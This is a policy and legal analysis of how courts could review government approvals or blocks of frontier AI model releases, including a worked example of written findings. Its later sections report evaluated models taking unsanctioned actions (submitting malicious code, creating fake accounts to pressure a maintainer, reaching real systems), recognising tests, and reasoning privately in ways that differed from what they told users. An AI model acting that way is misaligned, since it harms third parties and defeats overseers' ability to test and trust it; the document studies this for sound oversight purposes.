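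In 1991 the EU Court of Justice held invalid a Commission decision that refused the Technical University of Munich an exemption from customs duty on an electron microscope imported from Japan. The Commission had refused because it thought a European manufacturer made an equivalent instrument. The Court accepted that the Commission had discretion over technical questions, but reasoned that this made procedural guarantees more important. The Commission had to examine the case carefully and impartially, hear the university, and give adequate reasons. It had not let the university put its case, and its expert group lacked the expertise to judge the microscope. An AI developer could use the same argument against a Commission decision based on an evaluation by people who didn't understand the model.

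A developer has about two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul a decision addressed to it, and it can appeal the ruling to the Court of Justice on points of law. The judges can also change the amount of a fine. The Act allows the Commission to "request" that a developer restrict its model, and courts can annul only binding acts. A request probably counts as binding if the Commission can fine a developer for ignoring it, but no court has decided this.

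People other than the addressee have much less access to the courts. They must usually show that the decision concerns them directly and individually, which the courts interpret strictly. Someone who fears a model that everybody can use would probably fail this test, because millions of others are in the same position. Challenging the Commission for failing to act is also very hard.

| | Final decision? | Stated standard? | Written reasons? | Route to court? |
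|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Probably not, since developers can ignore it | A classified threshold | Not required | Practically none |
| Export-control letter | Yes | Broad national security grounds | Not under the APA | Only for constitutional claims and clear excess of power |
| Supply-chain designation | Yes | Yes, a statutory definition of the risk | Yes | Yes, for the company |
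| EU restriction or fine | Yes | Yes, the developer's duties under the Act | Yes | Yes, mainly for the developer |

### The bills in Congress

Congress could pass a law that creates a government decision for American courts to review. On 23 July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues from both parties. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office, describes it as a risk-based national framework for developing and deploying advanced AI. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, the bill grew out of a 269-page discussion draft published seven weeks earlier. By December, Congress also had a revised version from Trahan, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act to consider. None of these proposals is law.

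Court review under any of these proposals would depend partly on provisions that attract little attention. If Congress gives an agency the power to approve or block models and doesn't mention judicial review, the APA applies by default. A developer could then challenge a refusal as arbitrary, but the APA would not expressly require the agency to explain an approval, as with reactor permits. A bill could also copy the export-control law and exclude most of the APA, or copy the 2018 supply-chain law and send cases to a single court on a short deadline. The 2018 law lets judges see classified evidence, which would matter for a model that the government believes can break into computer systems. If Congress gave the decision to the President personally, the APA would not apply at all.

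If a bill treated a model as approved whenever the agency missed its deadline, a court might have nothing to review. This has happened with electricity prices. In 2014 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission split two to two on whether to block the results of a New England auction that had sharply raised prices, so the new prices took effect automatically. The consumer group Public Citizen sued, but the D.C. Circuit held in 2016 that it had no order to review. Congress changed the law in 2018. When the commission deadlocks over rates, the law now treats the deadlock as an order that challengers can take to court, and each commissioner has to write down their views. An AI bill could do the same when an agency misses its deadline.

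A law that only required developers to publish safety plans and hire auditors would raise fewer of these problems, because the government would not decide whether a model could be released. A court could still review a fine, but it would have no release decision to review.

### Is an approval a prior restraint?

An approval system might itself violate the First Amendment. Courts are especially wary of prior restraints, which stop speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that required cinemas to submit films to a board of censors. The Court held that under such a system, the censor must quickly approve the film or go to court, must prove there that the First Amendment doesn't protect it, and can restrain it only briefly before a judge decides.

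The NRC's licensing system does the opposite of what *Freedman* requires. The applicant has to show that its reactor is safe, can't operate the reactor in the meantime, and has to sue if the agency refuses. If *Freedman* applied to AI models, Congress couldn't simply copy nuclear law.

Whether the First Amendment applies depends on whether releasing a model counts as speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government told him he needed an export licence. A panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled for him in 1999. It treated source code as a way for programmers to express ideas, and held that the export rules gave officials too much discretion, without firm time limits or judicial review. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, so it isn't a precedent, and the government then relaxed its rules. The Sixth Circuit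 held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.

People can read source code like Bernstein's, but nobody reads the billions of numbers that make up a frontier model. Most users never receive those numbers and instead send requests to a company's computers. The government could argue that it is regulating what a product does, such as helping somebody break into a hospital's network, and not the ideas it expresses. Opponents could answer that a model like Claude mainly produces text, and that an official who blocks it because of that text is acting as a censor. Neither ruling on Anthropic settles this. Lin found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public statements, and the D.C. Circuit found that it had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, joined several free-speech groups in a brief supporting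 Anthropic at the D.C. Circuit.

Free-speech law might allow some approval systems. But if *Freedman* applies, export-control letters are the existing arrangement most vulnerable to challenge, because they take effect immediately and the statute excludes most judicial review. A law with firm deadlines, a narrow standard and quick access to a judge would be more likely to survive.

There are also practical objections. A company that waits for a review releases its model later, perhaps after a foreign competitor. The office that tests models may be too small. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a group that favours light regulation, who observed that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, a 90-day review would leave about six models waiting at any time, and a 30-day review about two. Officials who choose which partners get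 early access could also favour some companies.

### The case for a statute

Frazier and Rozenshtein accept these drawbacks but think the alternative is worse. They argue that without a settled process, the government will still get involved in releases, but through private contacts and on terms that change from case to case, and that it would have to improvise under pressure after a serious cyberattack. They published this argument on 26 May, 17 days before the Fable and Mythos directive. The directive fits their prediction quite well, although it relied on an existing statute. A new law would therefore also have to limit the use of export controls for the same purpose, or officials could avoid the new process whenever it was inconvenient.

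Anthropic took a similar position after the directive, although it had more reason than most to resent government intervention. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes a statement in which the company supported a government power to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A large developer can bear the burden of such a process more easily than a small one, so Anthropic's support doesn't show that the burden would be light.

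A power to block models is narrower than a requirement that the government approve each one before release. It would delay fewer releases and be easier to defend against a free-speech challenge if the government had to justify each block. But mainly developers would be able to go to court. If an agency looked at a dangerous model and decided not to block it, a challenger would face the same presumption against review that defeated Riverkeeper over Indian Point. Under an approval system, the agency would have to decide on every model, and somebody harmed by an approval would at least have a decision to challenge, if Congress let them into court.

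## What would reviewable findings for an AI approval have to contain?

In June 2026 the US government held back new models from two companies, then let both go ahead within weeks, and it published no findings for any of these decisions. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models needed an export licence for 18 days. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners on 26 June, at the government's request. The administration cleared a broad launch about two weeks later, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, complains that nobody knows what made these models too dangerous to release, or what would make them safe enough.

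If Congress required approval before AI systems were released and left the APA in place, a court could ask the agency to justify each decision. No American court has reviewed such an approval, so the best guide is how judges have treated other agencies' decisions. The table separates what judges would probably expect under existing law from what Congress or the agency would have to add.

| What the findings cover | Decision behind it | Existing law | Proposal |
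|---|---|---|---|
| The statutory standard | *State Farm* (1983), *Union of Concerned Scientists* (1987) | Answer the question Congress asked, using only factors it allowed | Say how much risk is acceptable, in numbers where possible |
| The model and its safeguards | *New York v. NRC* (2012) | Have evidence that reaches as far as the conclusion | Identify the exact version, settings and safeguards |
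| The tests and testers | *Overton Park* (1971), *Calvert Cliffs* (1971) | Put the evidence in the record and judge it independently | Name the testers, who paid them and what access they had |
| Uncertainty and margin | *Baltimore Gas* (1983), *Beyond Nuclear* (2026) | Disclose significant uncertainty and explain why it doesn't change the result | Give a statistical bound for each main test |
| Serious objections | *Beyond Nuclear* | Answer significant comments, if the law provides for comments | Publish and answer technical dissent among staff |
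| Monitoring after release | *New York v. NRC* | Use monitoring to support an analysis, never to replace it | Say which assumption the monitoring supports |
| Conditions | *Power Reactor Development Co.* (1961) | Leave a question open only if a later decision will settle it before the danger arises | Tie each condition to the risk it reduces |
| Reopening | *Beyond Nuclear* | Very little, unless the statute or the agency's rules require it | List the events that trigger a new decision, and set an expiry date |

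Several of these decisions concerned environmental studies, so a court might apply them somewhat differently to a safety finding. But a past record is weak evidence about new conditions for an AI model, as it is for a leaking pool.

Objections from the agency's own staff need special treatment, because the duty to answer significant comments, which Garcia applied in *Beyond Nuclear*, covers objections from outside. Courts normally leave memos in which staff advise their superiors out of the record so that staff can be frank, which means a judge might never see an engineer's warning. The agency can't leave out inconvenient test results, however, because they are evidence. A law could go further and require the agency to publish technical dissents, perhaps without names, with a short answer to each, though some staff would probably then write less candidly.

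### The developer's case and the agency's findings

A safety case is a developer's structured argument that its model is safe enough for a particular use. For example, a developer might claim that a model can't help a novice break into a hospital's network, divide this into smaller claims about what the model knows and what its safeguards block, and attach evidence to each. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes an approval system in which developers would have to make a safety case before starting to build a model.

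In nuclear licensing, the closest equivalent to a safety case is the company's safety analysis report. The NRC's staff write a separate evaluation, and the agency makes the finding. An AI agency could likewise use the data in a developer's safety case, but it would have to reach its own conclusion. Its findings should identify which of the developer's claims it checked, which it accepted without checking, and which it rejected. The agency also has to consider what the developer left out, since a company that wants approval has little reason to look for new objections.

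It matters who ran the tests, because a capable and well-intentioned developer can miss things. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search of roughly 141,000 transcripts of security tests for cases in which its models had reached the open internet. The search found three incidents of unauthorised access to other people's systems. It missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth, and Anthropic noticed them only while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator of AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

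Outside testers make mistakes too. All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. An agency should therefore check how a test worked as well as who ran it.

### What a clean test can prove

Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to get dangerous help from a model, and every attempt fails. The true success rate might still be above zero. If it were *p* per attempt, the chance of seeing no successes would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. At a rate of 1%, this is about 5%. Statisticians would therefore put the 95% upper bound at about 1% per attempt. (A quick way to estimate this bound is to divide three by the number of trials.)

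Even at a 1% success rate, an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To get the upper bound on that rate down to one in 10,000, the testers would need about 30,000 trials without a successful attack.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the testers tried ten methods thirty times each, and each method either always works or never works, they have only ten independent results. The upper bound on the share of similar methods that work would then be about 26%. The trials, however many there are, also provide no evidence about methods unlike the ones tested. For example, 300 attempts in English don't show what would happen in Welsh, or after somebody has trained the model further.

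Results also depend on the safeguards and settings. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested the security skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI (2026) reports that, in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI says that no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

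That is 21% of runs, but there were so few runs that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic uses for models on general release. An opponent couldn't fairly cite 21% as the rate for a model with those safeguards, and a clean result with the safeguards on would not show what a stolen copy could do without them. If an agency approves "Mythos 5" without naming the settings, a court can't tell which evidence applies.

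### A weak approval and a better one

In this invented example, Congress has created an AI safety office. The office may approve a model only if it has "reasonable assurance that the model, as released, will not substantially help an attack on an essential service". A company wants to release a model called Heron 3. The record contains:

- the company's safety case, which argues that Heron 3 refuses harmful requests and that a separate filter catches any it misses
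- 300 one-hour trials by a government laboratory, in which different testers without specialist training used Heron 3 to try to break into replicas of hospital networks, and all failed
- a staff engineer's report on 40 eight-hour trials, two of which ended in a break-in
- a letter from a university team, warning that customers could remove the safeguards by training the model further on their own data

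The office issues this decision:

> We have carefully reviewed Heron 3. Extensive testing by leading experts found no evidence of dangerous capabilities, and the company will monitor the model closely after release. Heron 3 will also strengthen the country's technological leadership. We therefore find that it is safe to release.

A hospital group with standing to sue challenges the approval, and a court would have several objections. The office found the model "safe", which is not the question Congress asked, and relied on technological leadership, which the Act doesn't mention. It didn't identify the version it approved or the tests it relied on. The engineer's two break-ins contradict the claim that experts found no evidence of danger. The office also ignored the university's letter. It promised monitoring without explaining how this would prevent an attack, much as the NRC once relied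 on its inspections of fuel pools.

The office's lawyer might tell the court that the company plans to limit sessions to one hour. Under the *Chenery* rule, the court couldn't uphold the approval on that ground, because the office didn't rely on such a limit when it decided. The court would probably send the decision back, and two unexplained break-ins in the record would give it good reason to cancel the approval as well.

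On its second attempt, the office writes:

> 1. The Act lets us approve a model only if we have reasonable assurance that, as released, it will not substantially help an attack on an essential service. We take this to mean that it must not enable people without specialist training to break into protected networks. We gave no weight to the model's commercial or strategic value.
>
> 2. This approval covers Heron 3, version 3.0.2, on the company's own servers, with misuse filter 7 switched on and sessions limited to one hour. Only 400 organisations whose identities the company has verified may use it. They may not train it further, and the company may not release the model itself for others to run.
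>
> 3. The National Test Laboratory, which takes no money from the company, ran 300 independent trials with this version and these settings, and nobody broke in. If real attempts resemble these trials, we can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% would succeed. In 45 trials the model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test. Excluding those trials raises the bound to 1.2%. We don't know how well other methods of attack would work.
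>
> 4. Our engineer recorded two break-ins in 40 eight-hour trials. We agree that this rules out long sessions, so we have limited them. The university team may be right that further training would remove the safeguards. Nobody has tested this for Heron 3, so we have not approved further training.
>
> 5. An attacker could try repeatedly. The filter flagged 291 of the 300 attempts, and the company must suspend an organisation's access at the first flag until it has investigated. Most attackers would therefore get only one attempt. We use this monitoring to estimate the number of attempts, not as evidence that an attempt would fail.
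>
> 6. We accept the remaining risk for these 400 organisations because few are likely to be attackers and the company can identify any that are. This is a policy judgment, and we would not make it for a release to the general public.
>
> 7. This approval lasts six months. We will reconsider it sooner if the company changes the model or the filter, if somebody uses the model in a real break-in, or if a new method of attack works in testing.

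A court would probably uphold this decision. It is only about a page long, but a reader can see what the office concluded and which evidence supports each conclusion. The office has also approved something much narrower than before, because the evidence didn't support a general release.

The decision still has weaknesses. A user might save the work from one session and continue it in the next, which would make the one-hour limit much less useful. If somebody had raised this before the decision, the office would have had to respond. The hospital group could also argue that a 1% risk is too high for reasonable assurance. The court would decide what the Act means, but would probably give the office some room to judge how much risk the Act allows.

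### Where the nuclear model strains

The NRC can estimate the risk of an accident from decades of data on how often pumps, valves and cables fail. An AI agency has no comparable record of accidents and no generally accepted model of the risk. The 300 trials measure how often an attempt succeeds, but nobody knows how many people would try or how much damage a successful attack would do. The office therefore can't claim a margin like the NRC's factor of 120. It could instead test the model under worse conditions than it expects after release, for example with more skilled attackers or with one safeguard switched off.

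Courts don't require a number when nobody can produce one. In *China Telecom (Americas) Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (2022), a national security case, the D.C. Circuit repeated a rule from an earlier decision that when the facts alone don't provide an answer, a court requires "only that the agency so state" and identify the considerations it found persuasive. An agency reviewing an AI system could meet this standard by admitting what it doesn't know and explaining why it decided as it did. But the rule would also make it easier to present a guess as expert judgment.

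Unlike pumps, AI models may behave differently when they recognise a test. A model may behave well because it recognises the test, so that a clean result overstates its safety. It may also behave badly, and the developer may dismiss the result because the model thought nothing was real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied the second problem for AISI by recreating the July test in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies produced similar results.

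They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. An agency that followed this advice couldn't dismiss a failed test merely because the model seemed to recognise it as a test. It would need another reason, such as evidence that the model behaves differently in realistic conditions.

The first problem is harder, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Removing the 45 trials from the Heron 3 results deals only with cases where the model wrote down its suspicion. What a model writes can also be misleading. In cases where a model was continuing sabotage it had already reasoned about, AISI compared the model's private reasoning with what it told users. Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, showed a mismatch in 65% of these cases, compared with 5–8% for two other Claude models.

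More realistic tests can make it harder for a model to recognize that it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a test setup in which none of the tested models could reliably distinguish the test records from records of real use. But the study lists evaluation awareness and the limited range of scenarios among its limitations. An agency's findings should therefore explain how realistic the tests were, and should not treat the absence of any written suspicion by the model as proof that it was unaware of being tested.

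Reactors also change much less often than AI models. A developer may update its model within weeks of approval, and even a small amount of further training can alter how it behaves. The NRC plans to revisit its generic environmental statement for licence renewals every ten years, which would be far too slow for AI. The NRC lets plant owners make some changes without permission if the changes would cause no more than a minimal increase in the likelihood or consequences of an accident, and owners must record their reasons. An AI agency could similarly decide in advance which updates need review. A new screen layout might need none, while any further training of Heron 3 might require the laboratory to repeat the 300 trials.

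A release review might also last only weeks. The June 2026 order limits early government access to 30 days, about a twentieth of the NRC's 18-month deadline for a new reactor. An agency can't both set its standards and test a model against them in that time, so it would need to adopt its main tests and thresholds by rule beforehand.

Rulemaking has its own delays. Mark and Scher note that an agency may need White House approval just to send the same questions to ten or more companies. They say this can take up to 208 days, though the steps they list add up to 268. They want Congress to exempt an AI agency from parts of the APA and from these White House reviews. An exemption from public comment could save months while still letting courts review the agency's reasons. But if Congress excluded the APA altogether, as it largely did for export controls, courts would lose most of that power.

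### Secret evidence

An agency can't publish instructions for breaking into a hospital to show that a model provides them. The D.C. Circuit has dealt with a similar problem in two cases about foreign-owned companies.

In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (D.C. Circuit, 2014), Ralls, a company with Chinese owners, had bought four wind farm businesses in Oregon. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that reviews such purchases, thought this one threatened national security, and President Obama ordered Ralls to sell them. The statute barred courts from reviewing the President's decision, and the judges did not question whether the wind farms were a threat. But they held that they could still review whether the process had been fair.

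The court found that the government had not given Ralls due process. The Constitution entitled Ralls to notice of the planned action, access to the unclassified evidence and a chance to answer it. Ralls had met officials and submitted its own material, but it couldn't respond to their concerns because it didn't know what they were. The government could keep the classified evidence secret.

Ralls at first gained little on the wind farms themselves. A trial judge ordered CFIUS to disclose its unclassified information and factual findings, accept a written reply and send the President an updated recommendation, according to *Judge Orders CFIUS to Disclose Unclassified Information to Ralls*, from the law firm Wiley. In late 2014, after producing documents, the government had not changed its decision, Mondaq's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation* reports.

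The constitutional right depended on Ralls already owning the wind farms. A developer already selling a model could probably make a similar argument if the government ordered it to withdraw the model. A developer applying for its first approval would have a weaker claim, especially if the law left the decision to the agency's discretion. Mark and Scher therefore suggest that regulators define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins.

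In *Ralls*, the court also held that it could still review CFIUS's own order, which had lasted only 57 days before the President's order replaced it, because Ralls could reasonably expect to face another CFIUS order. Anthropic could have made the same argument about the short-lived order against Fable and Mythos.

The *China Telecom* case shows how an agency can use secret evidence without depending on it. In 2021 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) revoked the American licences of a telephone company that the Chinese government ultimately owned. The FCC found that the Chinese government could influence the company, and that the company could monitor, disrupt or misroute American communications. In its order, it added that the classified evidence gave further support but was "not necessary to support these findings".

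The D.C. Circuit upheld the order on the unclassified record alone. The judges read the classified material privately, but only to check whether it contained anything that would have helped China Telecom, and they found nothing. The company had received two rounds of written submissions and a public comment period. The court held that the company was not entitled to a live hearing, partly because it didn't dispute the most important facts. The court initially filed its opinion under seal.

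An AI agency could follow this example by publishing its findings and putting the dangerous details in a sealed annex. A reader without the annex should still be able to follow the reasoning from the evidence to the conclusion. The Heron 3 decision meets this standard. The office can publish the number of trials, who ran them and what happened, and seal the exact prompts and software flaws.

Putting classified material in an annex doesn't work when the danger is secret. Suppose the office refuses approval because an intelligence agency has learned that a foreign service plans to steal the model. The public findings would then contain no reason for the refusal. *China Telecom* doesn't solve this problem, because the main facts there were public. If Congress authorised it, a judge could read the annex privately, but the developer couldn't correct a mistake in it without seeing it. Congress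 could also allow lawyers with security clearances to read the annex and argue for the developer. That would be a new safeguard, since *Ralls* doesn't require the government to disclose classified evidence.

Secrecy causes a different problem when an outsider, such as a hospital group, challenges an approval. The developer usually knows how its own model failed a test, so it can dispute much of a sealed annex from its own records, but a hospital group can't. The agency and the developer would both be defending the approval and might both want the awkward details to stay secret. The judge would then be the only other person to read the annex, and judges are poorly placed to spot a flawed test without help. Congress could let the court appoint an independent expert with access to the annex.

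### Refusals, approvals and who could sue

A refusal needs the same elements as an approval but can usually be shorter. If the company had asked to release Heron 3 with eight-hour sessions, the office could have refused because people without specialist training broke in during two of 40 trials. The APA requires brief grounds for a denial, but the office should also explain what evidence might change its mind, so that the developer knows what to fix.

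An agency can refuse an application before any attack has happened. In 2019 the FCC turned down an application by China Mobile, another telephone company, because its ownership left it open to exploitation and control by the Chinese government. The D.C. Circuit (2023), which described this refusal in a later case, had already held in *China Telecom* that the FCC could act on a predicted risk. But an AI agency would have to treat similar models alike. Mark and Scher read *State Farm* as requiring an agency to apply its criteria consistently and to have a reasonable basis for finding that a model has failed. If the office refused Heron 3 because of two break-ins and then approved a rival with the same result, it would have to explain the difference.

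The developer could clearly challenge a refusal, because it can't sell its product. It could also challenge a withdrawal or a condition. The findings behind a condition matter again if the developer breaks it. China Telecom had promised to take all practicable measures to protect American records and to tell the government about certain applications. The court found that breaking these promises was enough to justify revoking its licences, even without the wider security risk. An AI agency could enforce the one-hour limit on Heron 3 in the same way, but a vague condition to "monitor closely" would be much harder to enforce.

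It is less clear who could challenge an approval. In *Beyond Nuclear*, the court accepted that people who lived near reactors had standing because of the risk of an accident. A frontier model's risks are not concentrated around a site and may fall on millions of people. In *Public Citizen v. NHTSA* (2007), a case about tyre safety, the D.C. Circuit required challengers to show both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial probability of harm. A hospital that uses software Heron 3 can attack would have a better argument than an ordinary member of the public, but it might still lack standing. A competitor could show financial harm more easily, although courts also ask whether the statute protects that kind of interest.

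Congress could give hospitals, power companies and states a right to take part in the agency's review and then to sue. This would avoid the problem Texas faced over the nuclear waste storage site, when its comments did not make it a party to the review. But Congress can't remove the constitutional requirement of a real injury, so some approvals might never reach a court. That is a good reason to make the agency publish its findings even when nobody can sue.

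The Center for American Progress focuses on restricting models, and wants Congress to consider letting the President do so temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. Like any power only to block models, this would mainly let developers challenge decisions in court.

### Would written findings reward paperwork?

Requiring written findings may reward good writing more than good safety work. A large developer can hire people to produce an impressive safety case. The agency's best engineers may spend their time defending old decisions instead of testing new models. The agency may also prefer tests that produce tidy numbers, because reporting that 300 attempts failed is much easier than reporting that five experts spent a week looking for unexpected dangers and were left uneasy.

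This objection is serious, and the nuclear cases partly support it. After the NRC lost in 2012, it wrote a much better explanation and continued licensing plants. Disclosure didn't quickly change the result for Ralls either.

The first Heron 3 decision was easier to write, because an agency could use almost the same paragraph for any model, tested or not. The second decision contains claims that somebody could disprove, such as the version number, the 300 trials and the one-hour limit. To write it, the office had to compare the engineer's results with the release it was about to approve. An agency could still go through these steps without thinking, but outsiders could catch that more easily.

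Courts can also limit the paperwork. The Supreme Court accepted a very short explanation in *Camp v. Pitts*, and judges can overlook harmless mistakes. An AI agency should only need to discuss tests that could have changed its decision. Congress could set a page limit for the main findings and leave the data in the record.

The preference for tidy numbers is harder to fix. The agency could reserve part of each review for open-ended testing, and report what the experts tried and what worried them, even if it can't attach a percentage to the result. If it still approved the model, it would have to explain why those worries weren't enough to stop the release.
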